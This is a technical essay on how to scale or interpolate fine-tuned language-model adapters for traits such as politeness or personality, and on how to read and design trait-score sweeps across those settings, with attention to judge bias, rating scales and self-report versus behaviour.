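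In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that averaging weights and training with a stronger penalty give different trade-offs between new behaviour and old abilities. They trained a model with three billion weights to be helpful and harmless, then measured how much it forgot about translation, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. For a given reward, averaging the weights usually preserved more of these abilities than early stopping or penalties on the weight change. A comparison with KL penalties led to a similar conclusion. The weight midpoint can therefore be more useful than a model trained with a doubled penalty, even though it matches that model imperfectly. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' result, since they compared weight averaging with logit mixing, and tested conversation rather than forgetting.

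### Stopping training early

An early checkpoint from the fine-tuning run can serve as a half-strength model, and it needs no extra training if someone saved it. But a person who downloads a finished adapter usually has only the last checkpoint. Training also follows a curved path, so an early checkpoint generally doesn't lie on the straight line between the base model and the fine-tune.

The path curves partly because training moves faster in directions where the loss is steeper. In a bowl-shaped loss, each small step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance in each direction, proportional to the curvature in that direction. Suppose politeness depends on a direction with ten times the curvature of the one that controls response length. When training has covered half the distance in the politeness direction, it has covered only 7 per cent in the length direction. The weight midpoint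 covers half the distance in both. Early stopping therefore scales each direction by a different amount, and the two methods agree only if the weights move along a nearly straight line at a known speed.

In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) built intermediate personalities from adapters saved during training. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3-14B for the eight poles of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people by four pairs of opposites such as thinking and feeling. After every update, they saved the adapter and gave the model the questionnaire. The trait score was the percentage of points that went to the target pole.

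The score for feeling did not rise steadily. It was 61 per cent at step 3, 51 per cent at step 6 and about 96 per cent by step 38, and it reached 100 per cent at step 119. A checkpoint from halfway through this run would have been close to full strength.

Fusian, their method, keeps ten adapter checkpoints from stable parts of the run. A small network takes the desired score and sets each adapter's share of the combination, with the shares adding up to one. Chen and Pan trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the combined model's score came close to the target. The table compares Fusian with using the single nearest checkpoint and with Sun and colleagues' method of scaling a personality vector. The error is the average gap between the requested and measured scores.

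| Method | Error, all eight poles | Error, feeling | Error, thinking | Correlation with the target, all eight poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest checkpoint | 10.18 | 12.87 | 12.80 | 0.69 |
| Scaled personality vector | 11.36 | 11.21 | 7.51 | 0.62 |
| Fusian | 6.79 | 4.95 | 5.44 | 0.88 |

Of the two simpler methods, the scaled vector had the smaller error for three of the eight poles and the nearest checkpoint for the other five. The vector's error depends on how well its coefficients were chosen, and Chen and Pan say only that the choice was manual. A poor rule for converting a desired score into a coefficient would make scaling look less precise than it is.

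Fusian had an advantage in this test because its controller was trained with the same questionnaire that measured its error. The controller could have learned which combinations produce the right answers to the 50 questions for each pair of poles, without controlling the trait as well elsewhere. Still, searching for a combination does seem to help. For feeling, replacing the controller with a straight-line mixture of the two checkpoints nearest the target raised the error from 4.95 to 10.02, so even points between neighbouring checkpoints did not reliably have intermediate scores.

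### Diluting the training data

A model can also learn a weaker form of a trait, such as politeness, by training on a mixture in which only half the examples show it. Each strength requires its own training run. Halving the number of polite examples without adding others doesn't have the same effect, because every example the model trains on is still fully polite.

Imitation training teaches a model to match the distribution of its examples. If half of the examples are answers the fine-tune would give and half are answers the base would give, the ideal result is the average of the two distributions. In the earlier example, this average gives a probability of 0.41, the same as the coin toss, while a weight midpoint with linear logits gives 0.17. A model trained on diluted data should therefore produce a mix of polite and ordinary replies, even when its average trait score is close to an interpolated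 model's, as it was in Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis's comparison.

The model also learns which prompts go with which kind of answer. If all the polite examples answer complaints while the neutral ones answer factual questions, the model can learn to be fully polite to people who complain and no politer to anyone else.

Lin and colleagues mixed pretraining text into preference training to prevent forgetting, using up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data. This still did worse than weight averaging on two of three benchmarks, probably because the added text was only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining collection.

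With preference training, the reward can be diluted instead of the examples. Halving the reward has the same effect on the best model as doubling the penalty, so the ideal result is the product mixture. *Rewarded soups* (2023) applies similar reasoning to several rewards, and compares interpolating between models each trained on one reward with retraining on a weighted sum of the rewards. Interpolation was expected to perform about as well as retraining but sometimes did better, perhaps because averaging weights also reduces random variation between training runs.

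### Scaling a correction to the activations

The last alternative leaves the base weights alone and adds a correction to the signals passing between layers. Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, insert small trained modules at six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each module reads the residual stream h and changes it to

h + γ(α/r) W↑W↓ LN(h)

where LN rescales the signal, W↓ squeezes it to r numbers, W↑ spreads those back to full width, and α is a fixed constant. The coefficient γ plays the same role as c. It is 0 for the base and 1 for the trained model. The modules add less than 0.2 per cent to the base model's computation.

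Ekin and colleagues trained the modules mainly on Python code and measured perplexity on similar text. Perplexity fell from 5.34 at γ = 0 to 2.01 at γ = 0.5 and 1.71 at γ = 1. Half strength gave 86 per cent of the full-strength improvement in loss (the logarithm of perplexity), somewhat more than the 75 per cent that a quadratic loss curve with its minimum at γ = 1 would give. Perplexity then rose to 7.31 at γ = 2 and 219 at γ = 3. A version with a single module reached only 5.51 at γ = 3, probably because, with six modules in sequence, each later module acts on a signal that the earlier ones have distorted.

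The strength of a LoRA adapter can also be adjusted after training. vLLM and Diffusers both let users set c for an unmerged adapter, and a merged one can be rescaled by adding or subtracting some of its delta. Ekin and colleagues present adjustable strength as something that changing the weights does not offer, because a LoRA update has a fixed size once it is in use, but that is true only if nobody changes the setting. *LARA* notes that an unmerged LoRA adapter takes the same work per token as LARA for the same number of parameters. Of the two, only LoRA can be merged into the base, which removes that extra work.

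Halving γ closely resembles halving c, and the layers interact in the same kind of way. It does not reproduce the weight midpoint of a LoRA adapter trained on the same data, because the two adapters change the model differently. Ekin and colleagues measured only perplexity at intermediate strengths and do not claim that these settings give useful intermediate behaviour.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* adds a correction vector just before the logits. Only linear operations follow, so for the same preceding text, halving the vector exactly halves the change in every logit. This is equivalent to token-by-token mixing at λ = 0.5, but doesn't require running a second model.

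## What a trait score at an intermediate setting can and cannot show

People who set c to 0.5 usually want half of a trait, rather than half of the change in weights or logits. Suppose a base model scores 2 for politeness on a scale from 1 to 5, its fine-tune scores 4, and the model at c = 0.5 scores 3. These scores do not by themselves show that the midpoint has half the fine-tune's politeness, or that the base already had a little. Drawing either conclusion means treating c as a dose, the score as an amount of politeness, and the midpoint model as evidence about the base and the fine-tune.

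### The coefficient as a unit of dose

The coefficient c measures a fraction of the weight change from one training run. Suppose someone trains a politeness adapter for 500 steps, saves it, and continues to step 1,000, and the extra training doubles the delta without changing its direction. The saved adapter at c = 1 and the final one at c = 0.5 give exactly the same model, but judged by c alone, it has all of the trait in the first case and half in the second. In real training, the delta's direction would usually change too.

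Scaling two adapters to the same norm removes the dependence on training length, but adapters with equal norms can still differ in how strongly they affect behavior, as with the robot-arm adapters. A project on personality adapters found the same in a language model, though its results are provisional because they come from a working website and an unpublished draft, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026). The team trained 134 rank-64 LoRA adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, a hundred of them for adjectives that psychologists use as markers of the high and low ends of the Big Five personality traits. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated measurements, and found five directions in the space of weight changes. Each resembled one of the Big Five, but none closely enough to meet the usual standard for a match.

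The team added each direction to the base model or subtracted it. A judge model then scored the answers to 24 prompts from 1 to 7 on all five traits, without information about which setting had produced them. For each direction, scaled to the length of one adapter's delta, the table gives the change in the trait it moved most. Selectivity is the ratio of that change to the average change in the other four traits. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism, and intellect is close to openness.

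| Trait | Change with negative sign | Change with positive sign | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −2.1 | +1.5 | 10.1 |
| Conscientiousness | −3.5 | +0.7 | 2.8 |
| Emotional stability | −1.9 | +0.2 | 1.1 |
| Extraversion | −0.6 | +1.5 | 4.4 |
| Intellect | −2.1 | +1.1 | 4.2 |

Every change in the table comes from moving the weights the same distance, but the score increases range from 0.2 to 1.5 points. Equal steps along a single direction can also have unequal effects. For conscientiousness, the step down from the base changed the score five times as much as the step up.

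The dose unit can also be wrong. According to *Behaviour*, a page on the Personality in weight space project's website, a September 2026 audit found that the reference norm of 0.81 omitted the LoRA scale of 2, so a labelled dose of 2 added one adapter's norm, not two. The draft still describes its doses as multiples of one adapter's norm, and readers who take that literally will think one adapter's worth of weight change has half its real effect.

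A large weight change can also leave a trait almost untouched. *Behaviour and interventions*, the project's index of behavioural tests, describes training the same model on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The weights moved half as far as they do for a trait adapter, but the change had no recognizable place among the personality directions, and the judge detected only a small shift in behaviour.

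### What half of a score means

It makes sense to say that one model has half as much of a trait as another only if the scale has a meaningful zero, and most trait scales don't. Sun, Baek and Kim's base model scored 4.24 out of 5 for agreeableness, and the high-agreeableness fine-tune scored 4.69. A model halfway between these scores would get about 4.47, which is 95 per cent of the fine-tune's score. At best, it has half of the agreeableness that fine-tuning added.

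Even that weaker claim assumes that equal differences in score are equal differences in the trait. A rating scale puts answers in order, but the step from 2 to 3 may be smaller than the step from 3 to 4. Suppose customers perceive the second step as three times as large as the first. Then a model that scores 3, midway between a base at 2 and a fine-tune at 4, has only a quarter of the change that customers perceive between the base and the fine-tune. Uneven steps don't change the order of the three models, but they can make the claim of "half" false.

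Physical measurements avoid part of this problem. Half of a 65-millimetre increase in carry height is 32.5 millimetres, wherever on the scale it occurs. Researchers can also count some aspects of language, such as words per reply or the number of times a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. These counts have real units, but each covers only a small part of what people mean by politeness or agreeableness.

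### Averages and distributions

An average of 3 on a 1–5 scale can come from a model whose answers all score 3, or from one whose answers score 1 and 5 equally often. A company might accept the first model for customer service but reject the second, which would give half the customers a rude reply.

A histogram of all the scores can hide an important difference between models. Suppose one model answers every prompt rudely half the time and very politely the other half, while another is always rude on half of the prompts and always very polite on the rest. Their histograms are identical. Sampling several answers to each prompt distinguishes the models, because the scores for a single prompt vary in the first but not in the second. The second model may be usable if the rude half consists of, say, programming questions that no customer will ask.

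The 134-adapter team used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per prompt. This keeps random variation out of the comparison between settings, but it cannot show how often a model would answer the same prompt differently. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, recommend that benchmarks with subjective ratings keep the variation in those ratings instead of reducing each item to a single value. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed from leading conferences, only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

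### Ceilings, judges and broken text

A rating scale with a maximum score can overstate how much of the adapter's effect is present at the midpoint. Suppose that, without a maximum, a judge would score politeness at 3, 5 and 7 for c = 0, 0.5 and 1. If the scale stops at 5, the recorded scores are 3, 5 and 5, so the midpoint appears to show the full effect rather than half of it.

A small increase from a high baseline is not enough to show a ceiling effect. The unmodified Qwen model already scored 5.7 out of 7 for conscientiousness, so it could rise by only 1.3 points. The project's team first used this to explain why adapters for conscientious adjectives did poorly as amplifiers. They then trained an adapter on a full description of high conscientiousness, using *Persona Cartography*'s wording, and it raised the score by 35 per cent of the remaining range. This showed that a larger increase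 was possible, so the team dropped the explanation. A more direct test for a ceiling is to use prompts on which the base model scores near the middle of the scale.

Averaging over more answers reduces random judging error, but 24 prompts still leave enough to matter. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 24 prompts has a standard error of 0.20, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of 0.29. A trait that rises by 1.5 points from c = 0 to c = 1 rises by an average of only about 0.38 per quarter step, so neighbouring settings could easily come out in the wrong order. Using the same prompts at every setting reduces the error in these differences, but how much depends on how similar the answers are.

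Scoring more answers does not remove errors that always go in the same direction. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 answers from 25 language models, had three judge models rate them all, and had 151 people rate a sample. A model's average verbosity rating correlated with its word count at 0.87 when the judge models rated the answers but only 0.44 when people did. A judge that also relied on length when rating politeness would produce a smooth politeness curve for any adapter that gradually makes replies longer, whether or not they become more polite.

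Broken text causes a different error, because a judge usually has to give it some score. Suppose an adapter at c = 1.5 makes 30 per cent of the answers repeat endlessly, and the judge gives those a neutral 4 out of 7. If the remaining answers average 6.5, the overall average is 5.75. A setting with no broken answers and an average of 6 would appear to show more of the trait, although its intact answers show less. Discarding the broken answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the prompts that still get coherent answers may be the ones on which the trait appears most easily.

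The 134-adapter team added 72 evenly spaced combinations of the three main directions to the base model, and a third of them produced looping text on at least one prompt. Personality in weight space also reports, in *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*, that about 59 per cent of the responses in the corrected collection stopped mid-sentence at the 512-token limit, so an adapter that moves apologies or thanks to the end of a reply might seem to have removed them. The team had to discard three earlier runs because it had mistakenly left on the model's reasoning mode, which is on by default.

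### Self-description and conduct

Questionnaires are easy to run, and Sun, Baek and Kim relied on them heavily, as did Chen and Pan. They record what a model writes about itself, which may not match how it acts. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to be agreeable, then tested whether questionnaire scores or behaviour revealed which models had received the prompt. Self-reported agreeableness did so clearly, with a coefficient of 3.95 in a regression on standardized scores. The coefficient was 0.03 for sycophancy, which they measured by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a user's conflicting opinion. Across three ways of writing the prompt, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so the effect on behaviour was weak and inconsistent, though not always absent.

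Without these prompts, only about 24 per cent of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Broad traits predict particular actions poorly even in people, where the correlation rarely exceeds 0.2. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they would turn over cards in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average over three tasks. On those tasks, the best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07. A fourth task, on implicit bias, gave a negative correlation, as the researchers had expected from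 studies of people.

When the task moved to a new conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty about confidence fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Sycophantic behaviour in the shared conversation was unrelated to sycophantic behaviour in the separate one, so the questionnaire had probably influenced the test that followed it. Nine of the 11 models had no positive correlation left overall. Anyone who gives a model both a questionnaire and a behavioural test should therefore use separate conversations.

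Another possible explanation is that human personality terms don't suit language models. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Items on the same theme agreed closely, but the average correlation between self-description and people's ratings was only 0.09. Random error in the ratings cannot explain such a low figure, because people and judge models agreed with each other at 0.51. The 2026 paper *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* turned questionnaire statements directly into scenarios and likewise found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models.

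These studies mostly compare different models or prompts, whereas a sweep compares settings of one adapter. Self-description and conduct could both rise with c even if neither shows which of two unrelated models is more agreeable. The 134-adapter project is closer to a sweep because all its adapters share a base model. Across 100 of them, questionnaire and judge scores correlated at 0.40 for extraversion, 0.32 for conscientiousness, 0.04 for intellect and −0.15 for agreeableness. The correlation for emotional stability was −0.23, but a negative correlation is expected there because the questionnaire measures neuroticism, its opposite.

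Much of the disagreement came from the model's tendency to agree with any statement. The questionnaire was the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which Sun, Baek and Kim also used. Agreement indicates the trait on 28 items and its opposite on the other 16. On a scale where 3 is neutral, the unmodified model averaged 4.64 on the first group and 2.88 on the second. If both groups covered the traits evenly, a consistent respondent who averaged 4.64 on the first would average about 1.4 on the second. An index that measured only this tendency to agree correlated with the neuroticism score at 0.72 across the adapters, so an adapter that made the model more inclined to agree could appear to have changed its personality.

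A better questionnaire might still work. TRAIT, the multiple-choice test that *Persona Cartography* also used, correctly separated the high-end adapters from the low-end adapters for all five traits. Its agreeableness score correlated at 0.82 with the adapters' positions along the warmth direction in weight space. This correlation doesn't establish that TRAIT predicts what the adapted models do, because a position in weight space is not a measure of behaviour.

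### Whether the score measures the trait

A score has construct validity to the extent that it provides evidence about what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed presented evidence of construct validity. Among the benchmarks that defined their target, 48 per cent used a contested definition. Politeness also lacks a settled definition, because it can mean conventional phrases such as "please", tact, or deference.

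A trait score that averages several such components can be intermediate even when none of the components is. If the midpoint model scores 5 for conventional phrases and 1 for tact, its average politeness is 3. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately, which would show that the model uses polite phrases but is tactless.

Psychologists often check validity by comparing a new score with an established one. A sweep over c makes this check look stronger than it is, because any two quantities that rise with c will correlate. If politeness scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 come with replies of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, the correlation is exactly 1, even though reply length doesn't measure politeness. Two trait questionnaires could agree just as closely across a sweep while measuring different side effects of the same adapter.

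*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a similar problem with ability tests. Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so a statistical method meant to estimate an underlying ability can measure model size instead. Kearns improved the estimates by including size in the statistical model. The equivalent for trait adapters is to compare instruments across several adapters at a fixed c or a fixed norm. If the adapters that score as more polite on one instrument also score as more polite on the other, the coefficient cannot explain the agreement.

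Two instruments can still agree because they share an error. For responsiveness, Contreras found that self-description correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Correcting for length and formatting did not remove the agreement between self-description and the judges' ratings. This evidence is suggestive rather than firm, since it comes from only 25 models and a single test that just reached significance, but it is a reason to include some human ratings.

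### From the midpoint to the base and the fine-tune

The midpoint's score cannot show that the base model already has a small amount of the trait. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to end its replies with an invented slogan. The probability of the slogan will generally rise smoothly from near zero as c increases, because the network's outputs change continuously with its weights. The curve could look the same for a trait the base already had. Scoring the model at c = 0 shows whether the base expresses the trait in ordinary use, and prompting the base for the trait shows whether it can express it at all.

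The 134-adapter team gave the unmodified model a written description of each character and compared the resulting shift in its internal activations with the shifts that the adapters caused. The cosine similarity was 0.60 when the description and adapter were for the same trait and 0.34 when they were for different traits. This suggests that the adapters partly build on something the base model can already do when prompted. However, the same descriptions had guided the adapters' training, so some of the similarity may come from the wording of the descriptions.

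A smooth curve also does not show that the trait is a single quantity inside the model. An adapter might add greetings, soften criticism and lengthen replies through separate changes, and the judge could count all three as politeness. Their combined effect can be nearly linear in c even if each change follows a different curve. In the table above, the direction that best matched emotional stability moved that trait barely more than the other four, so the trait's rising score is poor evidence that the model has a separate quantity for emotional stability.

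A trait also does not seem to correspond to one direction in the weights, since the same training data can produce two nearly perpendicular deltas. The project's team retrained 40 of the adapters on the same data from a different random starting point. Each retrained adapter was closer to its own original than to any of the other 133, but the average cosine similarity between the two versions was only 0.018. The similarity is low mostly because the adapters are low-rank, so each random start confines the adapter to a small part of the space of possible weight changes.

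The adapters share a way of speaking, which is not itself a trait. *Persona Cartography*'s second training stage, which uses in-character reflections and conversations, added a common direction to all 134 adapters. When the team added that direction alone to the base model, the share of answers written in the first person and in character rose from 0 to 46 per cent. A fine-tune's high trait score may therefore depend partly on its tendency to speak as a person, and changing c strengthens or weakens that tendency along with the trait.

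### What a repeatable curve does show

A repeatable curve is good evidence that the delta causes the change in score. The experimenter changes only c and keeps the base model, prompts and decoding fixed, so a difference between settings that recurs in fresh samples must come from the weight change. Comparing two separately trained models gives weaker evidence because they may differ in many other ways.

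The direction that matched agreeableness moved that trait ten times as much as it moved the others on average. This makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation, because damage would probably change many traits at once. The team also trained 100 control adapters after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's training pairs. Factor analysis found no factors in these adapters, so the structure in the real ones depended on consistent training preferences, not just on the training procedure.

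*Persona Cartography*, an independent paper, also argues that trait adapters can be scaled and combined in predictable ways. The 134-adapter project supports the claim about scaling, since eight of its ten amplifiers and suppressors moved their target trait more than any other. These were built from ten new adapters trained on *Persona Cartography*'s own trait descriptions. The project's results for combinations were worse. In ten mixtures of trait directions, simple addition predicted the scores with a typical error of 53 per cent of the predicted effect, about two and a half times what judging noise would cause. Addition was more accurate for mixtures whose parts reinforced each other than for those whose parts opposed each other.

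Many practical purposes only require ranking the settings of one adapter. Someone who finds a chatbot too effusive at c = 1 can try 0.8 and 0.6 and choose the one that people prefer. The trait score doesn't need a true zero or equal steps for this, and the trait can be one quantity or several. The ranking holds only for the adapter and the kinds of prompts used in the test.

### Designing a sound sweep

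The first step is to check the weights. Comparing the merged model's distance from the base with c times the delta's full norm would have revealed the missing LoRA scale in the 134-adapter project. The midpoint comparison described earlier shows when a coefficient has been applied twice.

The researchers should then write down the expected curve before scoring any intermediate model. Suppose 2 per cent of the base's replies and 60 per cent of the fine-tune's are polite. If the share rises in a straight line, 31 per cent of replies at the midpoint should be polite. If the log-odds rise in a straight line and all the prompts behave alike, 15 per cent should be. Several hundred replies are enough to tell these predictions apart. Without a stated prediction, almost any rising curve can seem to confirm that the trait responds "proportionally". Contreras registered the study's plan before collecting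 data and listed every later departure from it, so readers can separate the planned tests from the exploratory ones.

Training the adapter from at least three random seeds helps reveal whether a result is specific to one run. Sampling several answers to each prompt is not a substitute, because it measures only the randomness of generation. The project's adapters from separate runs on the same data were nearly perpendicular in their weights, so their curves could differ too.

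A control adapter detects changes caused by the training procedure, such as the mistaken apologies in *Persona Cartography*. An unrelated adapter, such as one for mathematics, detects changes that almost any fine-tuning would cause. At each setting, both need to move the weights as far as the trait adapter does. If the trait delta has a norm of 1.6 and the mathematics delta has a norm of 2.0, the trait adapter at c = 0.5 should be compared with the mathematics adapter at c = 0.4.

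Claims about a specific direction can also be checked against a random direction of the same norm. The 134-adapter team looked for the widest gap between their trait adapters and asked whether it might be an unnamed disposition. In an early test, they predicted how adding this direction would change the judge's scores, and got the sign right for all five traits. When they repeated the test with revised directions, the sign was right for only three. Predictions for a random direction from the same five-dimensional space also had the right sign for three traits, and correlated with the judge's scores almost as well (0.73 compared with 0.74).

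At least two instruments that are prone to different errors should measure the trait. For example, a judge model can rate the tone of replies while a simple program counts how often the model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Comparing their results catches biases peculiar to one instrument. Having people rate a sample of the replies without knowing which setting produced them catches errors that two language-model judges share. If the sweep includes a questionnaire, balanced wording helps to reveal a general tendency to agree.

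To detect a model that alternates between two extremes at the midpoint, the researchers should sample several answers per prompt, keep every score, and report the spread within each prompt as well as the overall histogram. They should count loops, refusals and unfinished answers before looking at the trait scores, because the judge may have treated broken text as a mild or strong trait. Scoring other traits and testing general ability at the same settings shows whether the adapter changes everything at once.

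The work is manageable for a small model. Training a trait adapter, a control adapter and an unrelated adapter from three seeds each gives nine adapters. Testing each adapter at four non-zero settings, plus the base, gives 37 models. Each model produces five answers to each of 100 prompts, so the judge has to read 18,500 answers.
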